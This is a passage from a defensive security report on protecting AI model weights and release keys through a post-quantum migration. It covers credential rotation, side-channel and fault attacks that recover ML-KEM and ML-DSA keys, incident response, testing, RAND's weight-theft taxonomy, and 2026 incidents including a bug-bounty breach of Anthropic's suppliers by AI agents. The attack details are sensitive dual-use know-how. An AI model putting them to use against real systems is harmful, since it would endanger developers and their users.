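- A developer of AI models needs its own equivalent of notarization. The key service can play that role by refusing to release a file key for any version that isn't on its approved list.

### Secrets that need replacing after the migration

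Suppose an engineer logs in to the data centre's storage system with a password, over a connection that uses plain X25519. The developer moves the connection to ML-KEM in March 2027 but leaves the password unchanged. After Q-day, an attacker decrypts a login recorded in 2026, reads the password and logs in over the new connection, which ML-KEM can't prevent because it only protects the connection's encryption.

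Changing the algorithm protects only what crosses the link afterwards, so the developer also has to replace the secrets that crossed it before.

| Secret | How an attacker gets or uses it after Q-day | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and recovery codes | Reads them in recorded traffic | Set new ones over the new link |
| Access tokens and API keys | Reads them in recorded traffic | Revoke them and issue short-lived ones |
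| Seeds for one-time login codes | Reads the seed and computes every later code | Enrol each phone or token again |
| SSH keys used to log in | Computes the private key from the public one | Use a post-quantum login method and delete the old public keys from every server |
| SSH private keys copied between machines | Reads them in recorded traffic | Replace them straight away |
| Symmetric keys sent over TLS | Decrypts the files or traffic they protect | Create new keys and encrypt stored files again |
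| RSA or elliptic-curve keys that sign login tokens | Forges a token for any user | Replace them with post-quantum signing keys |

The private half of an SSH login key never crosses the link during a login, so a recording doesn't contain it. But the public half is stored on every server the engineer uses, and a quantum computer could derive an elliptic-curve private key from it. Replacing one elliptic-curve key with another doesn't prevent this. If the SSH software has no post-quantum login method, the developer can put the server behind a gateway that has one.

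The developer should upgrade the link and turn off its classical methods before replacing the secrets. If the engineer changes the password before the link has post-quantum protection, an attacker can record the new password as well.

Routine expiry will disable many of the exposed secrets. If every password lasts at most 90 days and all links switch by 1 March 2027, no exposed password will still work in June. The search can then focus on secrets that never expire, typically the passwords of automated accounts, SSH keys and API keys written into old scripts. Administrators' credentials should come first, because the rumoured weakness in P-256 might let an attacker read some recordings well before Q-day.

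### How sound algorithms leak private keys

An attacker can learn a private key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it or how much power the computer draws. In the toy version of ML-KEM described earlier, the cluster's secret was (2, 1), and it read a bit as 1 if the result was nearer to 50 than to 0, and as 0 otherwise. Suppose an attacker sends the numbers 10, 0 and 40. If the first secret number is 2, the cluster gets 40 − 20 = 20 and reads a 0. If it is 1, the cluster gets 30 and reads a 1. ML-KEM's defence against tampering hides which bit the cluster read, but the attacker can still learn the bit if the computation takes longer for one value than for the other.

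In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found a timing leak in the official code for Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. The code divides secret values by 3,329. Compilers usually turn this division into a constant-time multiplication, but when set to produce a smaller program, they may use the processor's division instruction, whose speed depends on the value. On a small Cortex-M4 processor, an attack using this leak recovered a Kyber-768 key within 4 minutes in all ten trials. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a related attack on Kyber-512 took 2 to 4 hours and also succeeded in all ten trials.

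The maintainers of the affected libraries quickly fixed the timing leak. Berzati and colleagues then found that the fix had created a new leak through power use, which let them recover a full ML-KEM key in about 30 seconds.

The timing attacks needed thousands of decapsulations with the same key. A TLS connection normally uses a new ML-KEM key each time, so the keys at risk are the long-lived ones that unlock weight files. The key service can protect these by checking the developer's signature on a file header before decapsulating, which keeps it from processing ciphertexts chosen by an attacker.

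Power attacks require physical access or a nearby sensor. A processor's power draw varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker compares many recordings of it, called traces, with what each possible secret would produce. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* describes recovering a secret number from an unprotected microcontroller with about 400 electromagnetic traces. An older statistical method needed roughly a tenth as many. For ML-DSA, *Zirah* (2026), a design for a hardware signer, cites an attack that found a secret number from 157 traces.

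In *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA*, Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann (2026) recovered keys using one leaked bit of the random mask in each signature, even when that bit was wrong 49% of the time. In the best case for the attacker, with no errors, they needed fewer than 1,000 signatures. A release key that signs four times a year produces 40 signatures in a decade, while an instruction key that signs 100 commands a day reaches 1,000 in ten days. The instruction key therefore needs stronger hardware and more frequent replacement.

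The usual countermeasure, called masking, splits each secret number into random parts. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, 2 can be split into 57 and 45. Each part looks random, so measuring only one reveals nothing about the secret. But an attacker can combine measurements of both parts, as Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* demonstrates. Using more parts usually makes attacks harder, but *t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) reports that a single trace was enough to break one masked routine that had ten levels of protection and a security proof.

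Masking also makes the ML-DSA circuit in Caliptra, a root of trust built into chips, about six times larger. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) reports this increase and proposes a much smaller design for one part of the circuit.

Fault attacks disturb the computation itself. In *When Randomness Isn’t Random*, Valsaraj, Ravi and colleagues (2025) fired a laser at a microcontroller so that it read its random seed from the wrong place in memory. The supposedly random values became predictable, which let them recover ML-KEM keys and forge ML-DSA signatures with success rates of up to 100%. They found the same weakness in the code of several widely used libraries. Checking each signature before releasing it wouldn't catch this fault, because a signature made with a predictable mask is still valid.

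These physical attacks matter most for the disconnected device and for HSMs that a thief could carry away. The main target inside the device is the key that decrypts its weights, since the keys it uses to check updates are public. For a server in a guarded building, ordinary software bugs are the greater danger. Bernstein (2026) demonstrated two kinds of ML-DSA bug and argued that they are a reason to keep an elliptic-curve signature alongside ML-DSA. Both bugs let an attacker recover a working key in under a second, and he expects 25% of ML-DSA libraries to have severe flaws when first released, according to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026). Standard test vectors should catch many such bugs, so the developer should run them on every library and HSM it buys. ETSI's *Secure Implementation Guidance for Key Encapsulation Mechanisms and Digital Signature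 Schemes* (2026) gives engineers advice specific to ML-KEM.

### The first three days after a theft

Suppose the public log shows version 12 of the example model with two valid release signatures, but nobody at the developer approved it. An attacker must have stolen or misused two of the three release keys. The bank waits 24 hours before it installs a logged release, so the developer has a day to respond.

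| Hours after the alert | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Stop the update servers. Phone the bank and the other sites, using numbers agreed in advance, and tell them to reject version 12. Block it in the key service. |
| 1 to 2 | Disconnect the release-signing machines but leave them switched on, so that investigators can examine their memory. Call the root holders. |
| 2 to 5 | Search the log for other releases that nobody approved. Treat the third release key as stolen too. |
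| 5 to 8 | Generate three new release keys on HSMs that had no contact with the affected machines. |
| 8 to 10 | Three root holders compare hashes and sign a root list that replaces all three release keys. |
| 10 to 14 | Publish the list. Rebuild the last good release from the archive, check its hashes and sign it again as version 13. |
| 14 to 24 | Install version 13 at one site, then at the others. Confirm that every machine now rejects a harmless test update signed with the old keys. |
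| 24 to 72 | Send a courier to the disconnected device. Replace every password and token that the affected machines could reach. |

Preparing spare keys in advance would save several hours here. If the root list already names three spare release keys as authorised but inactive, the root holders only have to activate them. However, a thief who finds the spares could wait until they are activated and then use them.

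OpenAI took far longer to revoke its certificate, but it had Apple's approval step as a second barrier. If the bank installed updates immediately, the developer would have minutes rather than a day.

An attacker who breaks ML-DSA can forge all five root signatures, so signatures from Ada, Ben and Cleo no longer prove that they approved anything. The recovery holders then reassemble the SLH-DSA key and sign a list that replaces every ML-DSA key. If someone breaks ML-KEM, the developer should stop sending weights until it can use another post-quantum method, a pre-shared key or a courier. If the fault is only in the software, the developer has to install the fix and then replace the keys, because keys that leaked before the fix are still exposed.

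### Where cryptographic agility helps and where it adds risk

The emergency plan depends on cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system. Vought tells US civilian agencies to choose algorithms in configuration files rather than in program code, so that administrators can change them without a new software release. He also wants key services and HSMs that support both old and new key types. For the example model, switching from ML-DSA to SLH-DSA could then take hours instead of weeks.

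The same flexibility creates a new risk, because anyone who can edit the configuration file can turn a weak algorithm back on without changing the program. Vought's memorandum partly addresses this by calling for devices that administrators can restrict to acceptable algorithms. The developer should also sign the configuration with the root keys and give it a version number, so that nobody can bring back an old file that still allows RSA.

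Letting engineers choose freely among many algorithms adds further risk, because they may combine them in ways nobody has tested. Defining a few complete sets is safer. Set 1 might use ML-DSA-87 with SHA-384, and set 2 might use SLH-DSA-256s with SHA-512. Each receiver accepts exactly one set at a time, so an attacker on the network can't downgrade it to another.

Every additional algorithm also adds code, and unused code tends to contain unnoticed bugs. If a small device has room for only one verification program, a single hash-based algorithm is a better choice than the ability to switch. On larger systems, the developer should send real updates under the backup set once or twice a year. Otherwise it may not discover until an emergency that the bank's software rejects signatures longer than 5,000 bytes.

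## Testing the protection and finding what it leaves exposed

Sending real updates under the backup algorithms tests the emergency plan, but the developer also has to test the protection it relies on every day. Users can't tell whether a transfer used classical key agreement or ML-KEM, and a receiver that trusts the wrong root works normally until someone forges a certificate under that root.

### Five tests

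| Test | Expected result | Still unknown after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Record a transfer of the example model and read the key agreement from its opening messages | Every connection uses ML-KEM-1024 with P-384, or X25519MLKEM768 at sites that need it | Whether the server would also accept something weaker |
| Offer the data centre only classical key agreement, then only TLS 1.2 | It refuses both and logs the failures | Whether other servers and internal links would refuse |
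| Show the cluster a valid certificate from the old elliptic-curve root | It disconnects before sending any weights | Whether other programs on the same machine still trust that root |
| Send version 7 of the model to a machine running version 8, then send an expired instruction | It rejects both, although their signatures are valid | Whether anyone would notice an update or instruction that an attacker blocked |
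| Declare a release-signing key stolen | Within 24 hours, every connected machine rejects updates signed with it | Whether anyone would notice a real theft |

The developer can automate the first four tests and run them whenever either end installs new software, because an update may restore old default settings. The fifth takes people away from other work, so running it once a year is more realistic.

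A tester can tell from a recorded handshake which key exchange group was chosen, without needing any keys, because TLS 1.3 sends the group's number unencrypted in the ServerHello: 4589 for P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, 4588 for X25519MLKEM768 and 29 for plain X25519. The tester should record behind the load balancer and inside the data centre as well as on the outside line. If the cluster opens 100 connections, its 100 key shares should all differ, since a repeated one means the software is reusing keys. TLS 1.3 encrypts certificates, so the tester has to check the cluster's own log to see which one the server used. A recording is also unlikely to expose a bad random number generator, because its output can look random to anyone who doesn't know the flaw.

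A failed connection doesn't prove that the server refuses classical key exchange, because a firewall or a mistyped address can also cause the failure. The tester should first connect with a hybrid group, then try again offering only classical groups and changing nothing else. The server should now answer with an error such as "handshake_failure" or "insufficient_security". If one of 50 servers behind a load balancer still accepts X25519, 50 randomly assigned connections would miss it about 36% of the time, so the tester should connect to each server directly.

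The cluster needs a similar test, in which the tester points it at a server that accepts only X25519 and checks that the cluster stops and alerts staff. The tester should also silently discard the cluster's hybrid messages, as an attacker would, and check whether the software retries with a classical group.

Cloudflare points out that the June executive order doesn't define "transition." Transitioning a system could mean that it supports post-quantum algorithms, that it prefers them, or that its owner has turned the classical ones off. A recorded transfer is evidence only of support and preference, while the refusal test checks whether the classical algorithms are off.

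The old-root test needs a certificate with the data centre's real name, valid dates and a signature from the old root. The tester can confirm that nothing else is wrong with the certificate by checking that a spare machine that still trusts the old root accepts it. Anyone who stole the certificate's private key could pose as the data centre to every machine that hasn't deleted the old root, so the developer should keep the key in an HSM and make the certificate valid for only a few days.

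Each test instruction should have only one fault. An expired instruction needs a higher sequence number than any the receiver has accepted, or the receiver may reject it for its number without checking the date. For the same reason, a replayed instruction must not have expired. The tester should then restore the machine from last month's backup and send version 7 again, since the backup may have restored an old version counter.

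For the rehearsal, the organiser picks the key to be replaced and the day without warning the staff, and tells one root holder to stay out of it, as if unreachable on a flight. The team should actually replace the key, because a discussion around a table wouldn't reveal that the bank's phone number is out of date or that one machine ignores new root lists. Even a realistic rehearsal is easier than responding to a real intruder, who might be reading the staff's messages.

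None of the five tests examines the mathematics of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. If someone has secretly broken either, every test will still pass.

### Listing every algorithm or starting from the damage

The developer can test only the systems it knows about. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NSA told operators of national security systems in its December advisory to inventory their cryptographic dependencies, including the mechanisms that check firmware, and to track vulnerable systems. The June executive order calls for guidance by March 2027 on the "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the algorithms, protocols and cryptographic software in a product.

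Cloudflare calls its alternative, which starts from the damage a break would do, a quantum impact inventory. It also covers which fixes are available for each system and what each one depends on. Cloudflare's complaint about full inventories goes beyond the time they take. They leave out systems that should use cryptography but don't, and they list keys without explaining what the keys are for. The difference is easy to see with three parts of the example model's route:

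| System | Entry in a full inventory | Entry in an impact inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Old update-signing key | ECDSA, P-384, stored in an HSM | A forger could update every device that trusts it; replace first |
| Link from storage to the model servers | None, because the link has no encryption | Anyone on the internal network could copy the weights today; encrypt now |
| Certificate for the public status page | ECDSA, P-256, on a web server | A forger could post false notices; wait for the supplier |

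An impact inventory depends on what people remember, so it will miss a forgotten server with an old backup of the weights, which an automatic scan might find. A full inventory also helps if an algorithm fails suddenly. If someone confirmed the rumoured break of P-256, a developer with a full inventory could find every use of that curve in an afternoon.

The developer should therefore start with the impact inventory and then use scans to fill the gaps, which Cloudflare also accepts as a later step. For weights, the developer can start with the file itself and list every copy of the terabyte, including backups and training checkpoints, and then every route by which a copy could leave. A thief could take the weights from many of the places on that list without attacking an encrypted connection.

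### RAND's 38 ways to steal weights

The most serious objection to spending money on post-quantum transfers is that an attacker can steal a model by breaking into a server or bribing an employee, without waiting for a quantum computer.

Model weights have leaked without anyone needing to break encryption. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited LLaMA, which Meta had given to approved researchers before it appeared online, and a model from the French company Mistral, which blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

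RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, though mostly to steal other things. The last column below gives this report's judgement of each category, not RAND's.

| Category | Methods | Example | Does post-quantum cryptography help? |
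|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | No |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | Only if the attacker gets the password from recorded traffic or by breaking a public key |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a certificate authority's private key | Yes, if the attacker computes the key; no, if the attacker steals it |
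| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten backup | Only if the backup is encrypted |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training a copy on the model's answers | No |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable | Yes, for taps on encrypted lines |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | Only for encrypted drives |
| Supply chain | 3 | Poisoning a software library | Only against forged signatures |
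| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee | No |

Of the 38 attack methods RAND lists, tapping a line is the only one for which post-quantum key agreement is the main defence. The count doesn't measure risk, because some methods are far more likely to succeed than others. Still, the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, while their opinions on the category that includes wiretaps varied widely. RAND says an attacker could capture weights in transit, but its examples of eavesdropping are laser microphones and a flaw in Zoom rather than intercepted model files.

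Misconfigured storage can expose as much data as a wiretap. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally published 38 TB of confidential data, 38 times the size of the example model, through an access token with excessive permissions. Weights have also been too easy to reach. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expects labs to confine the weights to data centres.

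RAND's examples also include successful attacks on the systems that establish trust. In 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. In 2012 another group exploited a weak hash function to create a fake certificate authority, which it used to spread the Flame malware. Flame is the closest precedent for forging updates after Q-day. It shows that well-resourced attackers will break cryptography to pass off malware as genuine software.

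### Transfers in RAND's security levels

RAND also defines five security levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Encryption in transit, weights kept only on servers |
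| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve without further research and development.

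At SL2, RAND tells developers not to send weights over public or unencrypted channels. The summary of that level names no algorithm, so a developer could meet it with X25519 alone. That is adequate against opportunistic criminals, who are unlikely to store a terabyte for years in the hope of getting access to a quantum computer. The states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop might well do this, so a developer aiming for those levels should upgrade the encryption it installed for SL2.

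*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's successor to its 2024 report, extends the levels to the methods used to build models and identifies 44 ways to steal those methods. The new levels supplement those for weights, so the 2024 benchmarks still apply to transfers. Experts consulted for the 2026 report rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker. An employee can reveal a training method in conversation, which isn't possible with a terabyte of weights.

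The AI companies' own commitments are much less specific about transfers. After the arrest described below, OpenAI said its security programme was designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", as quoted in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The statement doesn't cover how the company moves weights. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to migrate their systems by mid-2027, and that plan should cover weight transfers too. A more useful commitment would give a date after which every system that sends or receives weights will refuse classical key agreement, because an outside auditor could check it with the refusal test.

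### The recorder at OpenAI and the break-in at Anthropic

Two incidents that became public in October 2026 show how outsiders and employees can get at an AI company's secrets without attacking its encryption.

On 30 September, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors say they later found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September, many of which may contain trade secrets. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors have charged him with intercepting conversations, not with trade-secret theft or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper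 who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

He has pleaded not guilty, and on 24 November a judge ordered his release on $1 million bail, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the case is an example of the leak through conversation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. It is much weaker evidence about weight theft, because a microphone can pick up a training method or a spoken password, but the password would be only a first step towards getting the weights. The search found the device within about two days of its installation, but the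 alleged recordings span September, so searches alone may not have caught the earlier ones.

The other incident began as an authorised test. Cathedral, a security startup, took part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software, then turned to third-party business tools, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Cathedral's AI agents found a way into those tools within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that they reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models, but not source code or weights.

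Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the breach was. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

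The break-in is good evidence that a supplier's software can be an easier way in than the developer's own. It doesn't show whether Cathedral could have reached the weights. Internal messages sometimes contain passwords or describe where files are, so an attacker with more time might have got closer. Post-quantum cryptography would not have prevented either incident.

### Whether the line is still worth defending

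Public incidents are a biased sample because they include only attacks that someone noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. The absence of any known case of recorded weights is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is recording them, though it is not evidence that anyone is.

A recording of a transfer is also unusually hard to detect. A thief who copies the example model from a server has to log in, read a terabyte and send it somewhere, and any of these steps may trigger an alarm. A tap on a fibre outside the developer's buildings may leave nothing in the developer's logs. SecurityWeek notes that skilled attackers can also copy weights from a machine without altering the original or alerting the owner, so the difference is one of degree. But an owner who finds an intruder on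 a server can still stop the copying, which is impossible once a transfer has been recorded.

An attacker who records encrypted transfers has the large disadvantage of having to wait to read them. Someone who wants a current model this year has to steal it from a machine or a person, unless the weaknesses disclosed in December make it possible to break the encryption sooner. The wait makes recording mostly pointless for weights that lose their value in two years, but if weights will stay dangerous for ten, a patient state can record the transfers and also try to break into the servers.

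Better security on the servers will also make transfers more attractive to thieves. If a developer adopts RAND's SL4 limit on how fast data can leave and sets it at 1 megabit a second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy the example model. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work in practice, but even a perfect one needs an exception for genuine transfers, when the whole file leaves at full speed.

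The strongest reply to the objection is that post-quantum key agreement costs little. Cloudflare includes it in most of its products at no extra charge and advises buyers to demand the same from other suppliers. Suppose the developer still has to spend $200,000 on engineers' time, and that losing the weights would do $78 million of damage, which is the reported training cost of GPT-4 that RAND cites. The work would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of theft by about a quarter of a percentage point. The real damage could be smaller, because the developer keeps its own copy, or much larger if the thief uses the model to hurt people.

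This reply is weaker for signatures, because they may require new HSMs and devices. The reason to pay for them is that an attacker who forges an update can take control of systems customers already use, and guarding the weights against theft does not prevent that.

RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. The objection is therefore right about where most of a security budget should go, but it doesn't justify leaving transfers under classical key agreement. A developer whose researchers keep weights on laptops should remove those copies this week, while its network engineers switch the transfers to ML-KEM. The second layer of post-quantum encryption suggested earlier for ten-year weights is harder to justify and can wait until the developer has restricted who can copy the weights and checked what its suppliers' software can reach.
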